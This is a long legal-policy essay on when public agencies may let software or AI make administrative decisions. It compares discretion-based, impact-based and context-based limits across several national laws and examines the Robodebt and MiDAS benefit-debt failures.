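A fair comparison is between machines and real officials, not ideal ones. Ponce Solé concedes that people tire, have limited memories and show cognitive biases. They also produce "noise", meaning unwanted differences between decisions in similar cases. Families seeking a hardship waiver will see little justice in a result that depended on which official handled the case, even if either answer was lawful. Bello y Villarino (2023), in *A Tale of Two Automated States*, argues that agencies could design AI systems to reduce this variation.

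Ponce Solé replies that a programming error can affect many more people than one official's mistake. Models can also learn bias from their data, and people tend to trust a computer's answer without questioning it. Predictions based on the past favour the status quo, though people and circumstances change.

Both sides can be right, because a program can make fewer mistakes than officials overall and still be much worse for one group. This would happen if officials made 100 scattered mistakes on 1,000 claims, while a program made only 60 on the same claims, all of them against carers who work at night. But an agency that discovers the pattern can correct all 60 at once, whereas nobody may ever find the 100 scattered mistakes. The better choice depends on whether the agency checks for patterns and reopens old cases.

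Consistency also matters less if the legislature wanted officials to respond to individual circumstances. McCann cites the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that front-line officials should, as a group, keep a range of moral dispositions. That is a reason to tolerate some variation in their decisions, but not variation caused by fatigue or prejudice.

A machine could reduce noise while leaving the decision to an official. Bello y Villarino describes a system that compares officials' decisions with past practice and the law and flags any that are inconsistent with them. The agency might then have to tell the person affected, give fuller reasons, reconsider the decision or grant an automatic appeal. But if officials must write a longer explanation whenever they disagree with the software, they have a reason to agree with it, so the system could also make discretion more rigid.

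An agency that replaces officials with a machine also has to decide how good the machine must be. Bello y Villarino asks whether it should outperform the average official or the best ones, and whether cost should count when the machine and the officials perform equally well. The line between ministerial and discretionary acts doesn't settle these questions, because it allows or bars a machine according to the type of act, however well or badly the machine performs it.

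### Harm does not follow the legal line

Whether the law leaves a choice has little to do with how much an error costs. If the employer's reports for 11 of the New Jersey claimant's 30 weeks went missing, the records would show 19 weeks and $15,200. Both figures fall just short of what the state requires, so a program that correctly applied the rule to the records would refuse the claim. The claimant could lose up to $12,480 through a ministerial step.

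A discretionary decision can matter much less. If an agency wrongly denied a waiver of a $40 overpayment, the claimant would lose only $40. Under a limit based only on discretion, the agency could fully automate the refusal but would need an official to decide the $40 waiver.

The usual reply is that the limit is meant only to preserve the legislature's decision that a person should choose, and that other rules can deal with accuracy and harm. That is a fair defence of the limit as one safeguard among several, and the Council itself proposed 27 principles. But it does not justify assuming that ministerial acts are safe to automate. Perry looks at more than discretion, arguing that whether a strict rule is appropriate depends first on the nature and complexity of the decision and on its impact on the individual.

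### Choices that rest on patterns

Some discretionary choices seem well suited to machines. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, gives the example of a city health authority that must decide which fruit vendors to inspect. The law does not set the order, so inspectors may rely on a hunch, past violations or the memory of recently walking past a particular shop. A statistical model could instead choose the shops by searching the records for patterns associated with rotten fruit.

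Critics object that such a model finds correlations but does not reason about causes. Covilla, a legal scholar in Barcelona, answers that discretion does not always require causal reasoning. The inspector who remembered walking past a shop, for example, had no causal theory. Covilla would allow full automation only if the result does not harm the rights of the person affected and the machine does not make policy choices or undermine important policy goals. A machine could therefore choose which shop to inspect but not impose a fine. In public procurement, it could help officials draft award criteria from earlier tenders, but people would have to decide what to buy and how much to spend. Covilla would also have a person decide any appeal.

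The fruit example convincingly supports a narrower point than the one Covilla makes. A model can estimate where inspectors are likely to find rotten fruit, which is a question of fact, but it cannot determine whether the authority should try to find as many violations as possible, concentrate on shops near schools or visit every shop equally often. Once somebody has chosen the aim, much of the discretion has been exercised and the remaining work is largely prediction. A supporter of the legal limit could accept a model doing that work if an official set the aim and could change it.

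The prediction also needs checking, because where inspectors found rotten fruit in the past depends partly on where they looked, and a shop that nobody has visited has a clean record. A model trained on these records could keep sending inspectors to the same streets, where they would find more violations and appear to confirm its prediction. Inspecting some shops at random would help the authority detect this. Inspections can also do harm even if they affect no legal right, since a vendor whom officials visit every week loses time and perhaps customers.

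### Proposed replacements, applied to the unemployment claim

Ferrari Zumbini argues that the division between bound and discretionary decisions no longer describes how agencies work, and adds a second classification of decisions as human, automated or hybrid. In a hybrid decision, a machine contributes but an official decides. Combining the two classifications gives six types of decision. A speeding fine that a camera system issues by itself is bound and automated. A social benefit that an official grants after seeing an AI-generated score can be discretionary and hybrid. Some bound decisions remain entirely human because an agency lacks money or staff training, or because politicians do not want to automate them.

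For automated decisions, Ferrari Zumbini wants transparent code, rigorous testing and strict limits before use, and afterwards easy ways to challenge decisions and regular reviews of the results. In a hybrid decision, an official who departs from the machine's score should explain why, while one who agrees need only cite the algorithm's criteria. This makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, which is a weakness if the official is there to catch the machine's mistakes.

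Another proposal sets limits according to how much a decision affects the person. Covilla's condition about rights and Perry's attention to the individual both work this way. Bello y Villarino describes related checks in Canada, the European Union and New South Wales, which focus on a system's risks before an agency uses it. Such checks can apply to a ministerial act with serious consequences. But somebody has to estimate the harm in advance, and the same error can be minor for one household and disastrous for another.

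In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the American legal scholar Caputo (2026) sorts administrative action into three types by context. Type 1 is high-volume adjudication with little discretion, such as deciding benefit claims. Caputo thinks AI could improve this work considerably by processing applications, flagging borderline cases and explaining individual results. Agencies could estimate error and bias rates from samples and appeals. Type 2 is technical rulemaking, such as setting air quality standards, where AI could make complex evidence easier to examine. Type 3 consists of prominent choices between values, such as drug safety against patients' access to treatment. Caputo leaves these to people, because a machine that appeared to settle them would hide a moral choice behind apparent neutrality, which Caputo calls "values laundering". AI could still show who would gain and lose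 under each option.

The table applies the old limit and the three proposals to the New Jersey claim.

| Step | Limit at discretion | Human, automated or hybrid | Impact on the person | Type of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks worked | A machine may decide | Bound; any of the three classes is possible | A person should decide a refusal | Type 1: suits AI |
| "Good cause" for leaving | Depends on whether interpreting an evaluative term counts as discretion | Bound in the German sense; hybrid if a model proposes and an official decides | A person should decide a refusal | Type 1: suits AI, which flags borderline cases |
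| Waiver of the overpayment | A person must decide | Discretionary; human or hybrid | Depends on the sum and the household | Between Type 1 and Type 3 |

Ferrari Zumbini's classes describe the claim accurately but do not determine how the agency should handle it. The good-cause step would count as hybrid no matter how little the official contributed, as with human sign-off. The classification is useful mainly because it requires the agency to state what the machine does and which safeguards apply.

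A limit based on impact gives clearer instructions. The agency could let software approve claims and send every refusal to an official, even one that followed from simple arithmetic. This would help the claimant whose employer failed to report 11 weeks' wages, if the official asked for pay stubs. But automatic approval can also harm claimants. If the software wrongly accepted the worker's reason for quitting, the agency might discover the mistake months later and demand repayment of money the worker had already spent.

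Caputo's types are the most favourable to automation here, because they place benefit claims as a group in Type 1. Caputo describes the criteria for Type 1 decisions as relatively determinate and includes whether an invention is "non-obvious", which patent examiners have to interpret. By that standard "good cause" would also qualify, even though New Jersey's definition leaves some cases unsettled. Classifying the whole programme at once therefore hides the difference between counting weeks and deciding what counts as a compelling reason.

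The waiver fits Caputo's scheme least well. Forgiving one family's debt is too small a decision to resemble a national choice between drug safety and access, but somebody must still weigh the family's need against the public's claim to the money. If the agency told its software how to weigh rent, savings and medical bills, it would be making that value judgement for all claimants at once. Each waiver would then look like routine Type 1 work, even though the software's settings would contain the choice that Caputo wants to leave to people.

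## Laws that set the limit at discretion, and laws that do not

Legislatures differ on what a machine may decide. The general rules in Germany and Finland reserve some decisions for people because those decisions involve discretion or need individual consideration. Sweden's law contains no such limit, Italy requires a person to make every decision in which AI plays a part, and Canada grades systems mainly by the harm they could do. In autumn 2026 the Austrian parliament passed a rule whose test is whether an authority can trace a result to its own will.

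These laws are good evidence of what legislators were willing to trust a machine to do. It is hard to tell from them whether a limit prevents mistakes, because that would require comparing error rates under different rules. None of the laws sets a maximum error rate for machines.

### Germany's strict rule and its exceptions

Germany's general rule on automated decisions is § 35a of the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* (VwVfG), the federal Administrative Procedure Act. Since 2017 it has let an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither *Ermessen* (a choice over the legal consequence) nor a *Beurteilungsspielraum* (a margin in assessing whether the legal conditions are met). Online vehicle registration is a typical use.

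The ban on discretion excludes fewer decisions than it seems to, because German courts recognise a margin in only a few fields. The Trade Regulation Act, for example, requires the authority to close a business if the trader is "unreliable" and the public needs protection. This is a bound decision, and courts review the meaning of "unreliable" in full. The ban would therefore not stop a machine from judging whether a trader is reliable, but lawmakers would first have to permit automation for closures of this kind.

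§ 35a does not distinguish between types of software, so its wording covers both a calculator and a language model. A related rule in § 24 requires the authority to consider important facts that a person reports but the automatic process would miss. If a claimant wrote that an employer had failed to report some wages, the authority would have to consider the note even if the program had no field for it.

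Taxes and social benefits have separate procedural codes with a looser test. Under § 155 of the *Abgabenordnung* (AO), the tax code, a machine may assess tax unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing in a free-text field on the return. The machine may also attach conditions to an assessment, such as a reservation allowing later review, if a general order from the finance ministry requires them. § 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code (SGB X) applies the same basic test to social benefits.

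A discretionary choice could always count as a reason to involve an official, but neither provision makes that explicit. Germany's best-known limit therefore does not apply in two of the fields where German authorities make the most routine decisions. A benefit claim like the one in New Jersey would fall under the looser test.

The German parliament amended the VwVfG in 2026 without changing § 35a. The amending act of 3 July, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), mainly concerns electronic documents, early public participation and deadlines. The government planned to bring another VwVfG bill to the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026, according to the Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026). That bill is to cover deemed approvals, among other things, and whether it will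 change § 35a is still open.

With deemed approval, an application counts as granted if the authority misses its deadline, normally three months. The government wants to make this the general rule. Oddly, an applicant might then obtain a discretionary permit because nobody looked at the application in time, although § 35a would have barred a machine from examining it and granting the same permit.

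### Finland's test of individual consideration

Finland added a chapter on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee and the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman had objected that agencies were automating decisions without an adequate legal basis. An authority may now decide a case automatically if it has determined in advance that no part of such a case needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do.

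For the unemployment claim, an official could decide whether the worker had good cause to quit, then enter that decision into the software. The software could then calculate the benefit and issue the award without anyone approving the final result.

Case-by-case consideration is broader than discretion, since it can include weighing evidence or deciding what an evaluative term means. A Finnish authority would probably have an official decide whether a trader is reliable, even if the law allowed only one correct answer. Finland also requires a person to write the rules that the software applies. Agencies read this as excluding learning systems, which derive their rules from data.

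Unless the authority grants a request in full, the person affected must be able to ask for a free review by a human. A companion act requires agencies to document, test and monitor their software. These safeguards matter because the authority decides in advance which cases are simple, and could treat different kinds of cases as one class, as Stanislaus County did. The review would correct such a mistake only for people who asked for it.

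Two Spanish regions have set similar limits. Catalonia's Law 26/2010 allows automation only for acts that a program can produce from objective criteria and parameters. In 2021, Aragon limited automation to acts that involve no discretion.

### Spain and Sweden: no limit by type of decision

Spain's national law is less restrictive than the rules of these two regions. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 covers acts that an administration performs entirely by electronic means, without the direct involvement of a public employee. The administration must first name the bodies responsible for the system's specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control, and for any audit of its source code. It must also name the body that answers for the decision if someone challenges it. These requirements address the concern that nobody will be accountable for an automated decision, but they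 do not limit the discretion a system may exercise. Ponce Solé's "reserve of humanity" would add such a limit.

Under section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2018, one official may make a decision alone, several may make it together, or the authority may make it automatically. The government wanted agencies to be able to automate decisions without needing a special law for each use.

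The Swedish act still requires an authority to be objective, investigate the case sufficiently and give clear reasons for a decision that significantly affects someone. The duty to give reasons used to restrict automation in practice, because older software could explain little. It gives less protection against language models, which can write reasons that may not reflect how they reached the result.

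### Austria: tracing a decision to the authority's will

Austrian administrative law resembles German law in many ways, but its new rule on automation has a different basis. Under § 18 of the *Allgemeines Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* (AVG), the General Administrative Procedure Act, a human official must approve every written decision, even if a machine produces thousands of them. In June 2026 the government proposed an exception, § 18a, whose text is in the Austrian Parliament's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert werden*.

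The proposal rests on two rulings by the Constitutional Court, which the explanatory notes published by the Austrian Parliament summarise. In 1980 the Court considered when a computer-made decision still came from the authority that the law had empowered. It accepted two arrangements:

1. The responsible official approves the printed decision.
2. The authority approves the program in advance, and the program leaves the computer staff no room to decide anything. They may type in answers to the program's questions, but only if those answers are completely determined.

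In 1987 the Court upheld *Computerbescheide*, computer-made decisions that named no approving official. It held that the constitution does not require a particular person to have formed an intention about the decision. But the authority named on the decision must have caused it, and must be able to exert a "determining influence" on the automated process. If another body produced and issued decisions in an authority's name without that authority's involvement, people would lose protection that the constitution guarantees.

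The Administrative Court added in 2006 that the responsible office does not have to write the program itself. A contractor may also enter the data and run the software on the authority's behalf.

§ 18a would turn these rulings into a general rule. First, the type of case must be suitable for full automation, given its facts, its legal questions and the state of technology. The highest authority in the field lists suitable types by regulation, and the deciding authority may do so where no such regulation exists. Second, the authority must have a determining influence on the process. This requires, at a minimum, sufficient technical traceability, a documented test phase before use, the ability to intervene, and continuing checks.

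#### Discretion settled in advance

According to the Austrian Parliament's notes, neither *Ermessen* (discretion) nor leeway in applying an evaluative term rules out full automation by itself. The notes cite legal scholars who argue that an authority can automate a discretionary decision if it fixes in advance, by regulation or internal decree, how it will use its discretion. The authority would sort foreseeable cases into groups and program a result for each. For example, a ministry might decree that it will always forgive debts under €100 for households on the minimum income.

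This is the "anticipation" of discretion that Ferrari Zumbini describes, and here it has a legislature's approval. If a family fits none of the groups, the authority must be able to stop the process and give the case to an official, but the bill does not specify when it has to do so.

According to the notes, advance grouping is expected mainly for decisions with a simple structure. The most clearly suitable types of case are mass procedures that the law largely determines and that raise hardly any questions of interpretation. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples. Austria may therefore start with much the same decisions as Germany, even though its law allows it to go further.

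#### Rule-based software and learning systems

According to the Austrian Parliament's notes, the type of software matters more than whether a decision involves discretion. For a rule-based system, it can be enough for an official, such as the head of the authority, to approve its use. The program fixes the result for every possible input, so approving the program amounts to approving all its results.

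This reasoning does not apply to a system based on machine learning, because people often cannot trace or exactly predict its results. Irrelevant or discriminatory factors may also influence the results without anyone noticing. The authority must therefore be able to trace the training data and must test the system before relying on it. The system normally may not keep changing how it reaches results. If the law changes, the authority must adapt the system, approve it again and repeat the tests.

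The notes nevertheless reject a standard of traceability that no learning system could meet. At a minimum, the authority must have the information it needs, given the state of the art, to make a well-founded forecast of the system's results.

A forecast is a weaker link to the authority's will than the one the Court accepted in 1980. If an authority tests a language model on 1,000 old files and finds 970 correct results, it can expect about 1,500 mistakes in the next 50,000 similar cases. It cannot identify those mistakes beforehand, and nobody at the authority will have chosen any of them. The Court had insisted that the computer staff have no room to decide, but with a language model that room exists in the program itself.

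The 1987 ruling supports a more permissive view because it does not require anyone to have intended the individual result. An authority cannot foresee everything its human officials will decide either. If control over the process is enough, careful testing and supervision might satisfy the constitution. Both rulings concerned software that followed fixed instructions, so they do not settle the question for language models.

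#### Safeguards and human sign-off

The bill gives anyone who receives a fully automated decision two weeks to object, without having to prove a mistake. Under the Austrian Parliament's text, an objection cancels the decision, and the authority may not fully automate the new one. The notice must state that the decision was fully automated, and the authority must publish online which types of case it handles this way.

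According to the Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen* of March 2026, an earlier draft would have let people refuse full automation at the start of a case. The June bill has no such right, so people can insist on a human only after the machine has decided. Someone who is ill or does not understand the letter could miss the two-week deadline. The June notes describe a plain-language summary with each decision, which would help, but the bill's text does not require one.

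The definition of full automation prevents an authority from avoiding these safeguards with a token signature. According to the Austrian Parliament's notes, a machine's draft falls under the ordinary rule only if an official examines its content comprehensively and then confirms it. A decision still counts as fully automated if an official only makes spot checks or enters data at the start.

The bill extends § 18a to anonymous penalty notices, which authorities send to someone, such as a car's registered keeper, who is likely to know who committed a minor offence. Authorities issued about 5.8 million of these notices in 2024, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Vorblatt*, the impact sheet for the March draft. The sheet contains no estimate of the savings from full automation, because nobody could predict how much authorities would use it.

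#### Passage through parliament

In committee, the opposition parties asked for changes to the bill but did not reject it in principle (APA-OTS, *KI in der Verwaltung*, 2026). The lower house passed it on 23 September 2026 (APA-OTS, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026), and the upper house approved it on 8 October (APA-OTS, *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026). Under the bill, § 18a takes effect at the end of the day on which the law gazette publishes it.

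Under § 18a, a learning system may decide cases without an official if the authority meets the conditions, but some supporters described the law more narrowly. In the lower house, Wolfgang Gerstl of the conservative ÖVP promised that no decision would simply be left to an AI. Muna Duzdar of the social democratic SPÖ said the aim was to automate existing data and information, not to have AI handle cases independently, APA-OTS reported.

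Veit Dengler, an independent member, wanted the law to treat generative AI separately from other automation. The *Offener Brief AVG* from the digital-rights group epicenter.works accepted full automation for clearly defined, low-risk, rule-based mass procedures, but it also argued that the bill took too little account of how differently language models work. This criticism is fair of the statute's wording, since § 18a lists the same requirements for every system and the stricter treatment of machine learning appears only in the notes.

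The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, objected that the March draft attributed decisions only to "the authority", and wanted a human to bear final responsibility. Süleyman Zorba of the Greens complained that authorities, not parliament, would choose what to automate. He also criticised a power that lets an authority cancel or change an automated decision within two months. The authority must protect acquired rights as far as possible, but a family that had received a subsidy could not be sure of keeping it during those two months.

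### Italy: a person makes every decision

Article 14 of Italy's Law 132/2025 allows public administrations to use AI only to support decisions, and makes a person solely responsible for them. The article does not distinguish between bound and discretionary decisions, so a language model could not make even a bound decision, such as issuing a dog licence, by itself.

A simple rule-based program probably could. The Italian law uses the EU's definition of an AI system, which is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Such programs must still meet conditions that Italian judges have developed. Italy's limit therefore depends on the type of system, not the type of decision.

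Article 14 protects the responsible person's autonomy and power to decide, but it does not specify how thoroughly that person must examine the file. An official could therefore be legally responsible for refusals they had barely read.

### Limits based on the effect on people

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a government policy rather than a statute, has applied to federal departments since 2019. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire that produces a score and one of four impact levels. The effects of a decision range from minor, brief and reversible at Level I to very serious and permanent at Level IV. A department may let a system decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

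Discretion is one of many factors in the questionnaire. A department must state whether the system will replace human decisions that require judgement or discretion, and the answer can raise the score. The department can therefore automate a discretionary decision if its effects are minor, but may need a person to make even a ministerial decision if the effects are serious. This matches the limits on automation to the possible harm better than the German rule does, but it depends on departments assessing their own systems honestly.

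#### European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, also sets its limit by a decision's effects. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A country can authorise such decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards, which is one reason European laws combine permission to automate with rights to object. The article explicitly guarantees human intervention for decisions based on a contract or consent, but it lets the legislature choose the safeguards for decisions authorised by law. According to the Austrian Parliament's impact sheet, the draft of § 18a met these requirements.

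The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. Its high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their output, override it and stop the system. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

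One exception in the Act resembles the idea of a ministerial act. A system in a listed field is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, does not materially influence the decision and does not profile people. Software that sorts incoming letters would probably qualify. Software that reads wages from pay stubs is a harder case because a claimant could lose the whole benefit over one misread figure, even though the task looks clerical.

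#### United States

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights or access to government services. The agency must then test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and offer human review or an appeal where appropriate. An agency cannot avoid these duties by having an official sign a decision that still rests mainly on the AI's output. But a later administration can replace the memorandum without Congress, just as M-25-21 replaced its 2024 predecessor.

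A New York law signed in December 2024 required meaningful human review when state agencies used automated systems to deliver public benefits or make other decisions that materially affected people's rights or welfare. Amendments in 2025 scaled the law back and put more weight on disclosing which systems agencies use.

### The laws compared

The table gives the year in which each rule took effect, unless it states otherwise.

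| Law | Year | Test | Machine learning | Right to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, § 35a VwVfG | 2017 | Another provision permits it; no discretion or margin | Not addressed | No special right |
| Germany, § 155 AO and § 31a SGB X | 2017 | No reason for an official to handle the case | Not addressed | For tax, a free-text entry brings in an official |
| Finland, Administrative Procedure Act | 2023 | No case-by-case consideration needed, or an official has done it | Agencies read the law as excluding it | Free review, unless the request was granted in full |
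| Sweden, Administrative Procedure Act | 2018 | No special test | Not addressed | No special right |
| Spain, Law 40/2015 | 2016 | Responsible bodies named in advance | Not addressed | No special right |
| Austria, § 18a AVG | Passed 2026 | Suitable type of case; authority has a determining influence | Allowed after testing | Objection within two weeks leads to a human decision |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | 2025 | AI may only support a decision | Allowed as support | A person makes every decision |
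| Canada, federal directive | 2019 | Impact level | Allowed | A person decides at Levels III and IV |
| GDPR, Article 22 | 2018 | Legal authorisation with safeguards, a contract or consent | Allowed | Explicit for contract and consent; otherwise set by the authorising law |
| EU AI Act | 2027 for benefits | Risk class | Allowed | Oversight, but generally no approval of each case |
| United States, M-25-21 | 2025 | Significant effect on rights or safety, among others | Allowed | Review or appeal where appropriate |
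| New York, state agencies | Signed 2024 | Effect on people, as first signed; disclosure after amendment | Allowed | Meaningful review, as first signed |

Germany, Sweden and Spain do not mention machine learning in these provisions because their legislators wrote them with older software in mind. An agency in any of the three could argue that it may use machine learning because the law does not prohibit it. Austria and Italy legislated after language models had become common, but their legislators still reached different views of what the technology can safely do. Austria would let a tested system decide, while Italy would not.

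In the unemployment claim, nearly all of these laws would accept a rule-based program for the weeks worked, though Canada might require a person if a refusal had serious effects. The laws differ widely on good cause. A Finnish official would have to consider the worker's reason. German law has a similar test, under which people who quit without an "important reason" can lose up to 12 weeks of benefit. Under § 31a SGB X, a machine could apply that test unless something in the case called for an official. An Austrian authority would have to show that the question was suitable for automation, which would be difficult while cases like the shouting supervisor remained unsettled.

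The laws split differently over the waiver. Germany's § 35a, if it applied, would require a person to decide it, and Finnish law would require an official to consider the family's hardship. An Austrian ministry could try to settle most waivers in advance by a decree that sets fixed limits on debt and income. Sweden's one-sentence rule would let the agency automate the waiver without such a decree, as long as the agency could investigate each family's circumstances and explain the result.

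## Benefit debts and fraud findings treated as calculation

Nearly all the laws compared above would let software calculate a benefit. Four benefit programmes went badly wrong at tasks that resembled such calculations: Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS, Dutch childcare benefits and Tennessee's Medicaid eligibility system. A ban on automating discretion would probably not have stopped any of them. In Australia and Michigan, agencies put unproved facts into a calculation. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court had ruled that officials had no choice about repayment, and later reversed its position. Tennessee automated decisions that were ministerial and still got many of them wrong.

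### Robodebt: yearly pay divided by 26

Australia pays income support every fortnight. Under the Social Security Act 1991, the amount depends on the person's income in that fortnight, and a past payment becomes a debt only if the person was not entitled to it. Once an official knows the fortnightly income, the law fixes the amount of any debt, so calculating it is a ministerial act.

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people who might have under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps. The software divided the yearly pay that employers had reported to the tax office evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared for each one. If the averaged figure was higher, the department invited the person to prove that the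 declaration was right, and it demanded repayment from anyone who did not.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefit for the other 13. The year's pay is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. To keep the sums simple, suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

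| Income used for the 13 benefit fortnights | Income per fortnight | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit due in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | A$0 | A$500 | A$6,500 |
| Averaged | A$1,000 | A$50 | A$650 |

The department would demand the difference of A$5,850, and could add a 10% penalty of A$585, although the person owed nothing. Someone else who earned A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, claimed for 13 of them and declared no income would have the same A$26,000 on record but would owe the A$5,850. Software that has only the yearly total cannot distinguish these two people, even though its arithmetic is correct.

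Averaging gives the right answer when pay is steady. The declarations in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) therefore covered only debts based solely on averaging, where the government had no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount. But many people on benefits have irregular work. Peter Whiteford, who reported to the Royal Commission into the scheme, noted in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging worked particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

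#### Removing the step that established the facts

Before the online system began, officers who found a mismatch asked the employer for dated income figures, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, according to Royal Commission findings reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The predicted savings depended on taking officers out of most cases.

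In March 2018 the department demanded A$2,924.28 and a penalty of A$291.10 from Deanna Amato, who had received a student benefit in 2012. The debt exceeded the A$2,882.20 the department had paid her for the period because it included a fortnight in which she received no benefit. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), the letters went to an old address, and Amato learned of the debt only after the government had taken her tax refund of A$1,709.87. When she contacted the department, a compliance officer checked the file and removed the extra fortnight but did not change the averaging. After she sued, the department obtained records from her employer and bank and concluded that she owed nothing.

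The officer looked at Amato's case individually but relied on the same yearly figure as the software. Human review could have prevented the debt only if the officer had asked for better evidence.

#### Warnings and settlements

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and included a promise that the department would not change how it assessed income. The Royal Commission found that results from the pilot implied that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Tribunal members rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the department kept using it.

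In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme and concluded that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission. It classed both officials' behaviour as serious corrupt conduct but did not refer either for prosecution, because there was too little evidence admissible in a criminal court. Some of the people running the scheme therefore had reason to know that its automated calculation lacked a legal basis, and a clearer rule about discretion would not have made them disclose it.

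The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process were unlawful. It conceded Amato's case the same month, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019). By then it had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

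The government promised to withdraw the debts and refund the money, and paid a further A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. The Royal Commission then published documents supporting a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was lawful. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach approved an additional settlement of up to A$548.5 million. It includes A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Most can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment. Some people who were close to a recipient can also claim if a debt contributed to the recipient's death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class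 action settlement*, the fixed payments are expected to end in March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028.

#### What a ban on automating discretion would have changed

The Administrative Review Council's 2004 principle against automating discretion did not cover Robodebt, because the Act gave officials no choice about the size of a debt. The definition in *Mississippi v. Johnson* would have been more useful, because under it a ministerial duty arises only under conditions "admitted or proved to exist". The department had not proved anyone's fortnightly income, so it was not yet in a position to perform the ministerial step of calculating a debt.

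The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, clear ways to seek review, and a body with the power to audit systems. It also recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Such experts could have caught the error, because anyone who knew both the Act and the formula could have seen that a yearly figure does not establish fortnightly income. The Commission also recommended that the government bring back the Administrative Review Council.

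### MiDAS: silence treated as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency tried to infer people's intentions from mismatched data. Under state law, a claimant who received too much by mistake had to repay the money, but one who deliberately deceived the agency could also owe a penalty of up to four times the amount. To impose the penalty, the agency had to establish both that the payment was wrong and that the claimant intended to deceive it.

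Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), opened to claimants in October 2013. MiDAS compared claims with records from employers and government bodies and spread income evenly over time. Suppose a claimant earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the other eight. MiDAS would treat the pay as $500 a week for the whole quarter, so each of those eight reports would look false.

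After finding a mismatch, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire with a multiple-choice question. The agency had programmed fixed sequences of tests, called logic trees, to turn certain answers into a finding of fraud. Failing to return the questionnaire also led to a fraud finding, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Many questionnaires went to online accounts that claimants had stopped using.

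An unanswered questionnaire is weak evidence of intent. Suppose MiDAS flags 1,000 people, of whom 50 lied, and none of those 50 reply. Suppose 300 of the 950 honest people also fail to reply, because they have moved or no longer check the account. Then only 50 of the 350 people who didn't reply, or 14%, committed fraud. The real proportions in Michigan are unknown, but the agency could not assume that honest people would answer.

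A state review of about 22,000 findings concluded that 93% did not involve fraud, according to a summary of the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). In 2017 the agency completed a larger review of 62,784 findings. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the software made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that involved staff, and it refunded about $21 million. Even without fraud, some of these people may still have received too much by mistake.

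The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told its director that the system was finding fraud too often. In September, a US Department of Labor official wrote to the director that fraud findings required a complete investigation and could not come from an automated system. The director replied that staff had found no such limit in the federal rules. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* describes these exchanges. An agency manager, who was a lawyer, testified to having unsuccessfully advised against the fraud logic trees.

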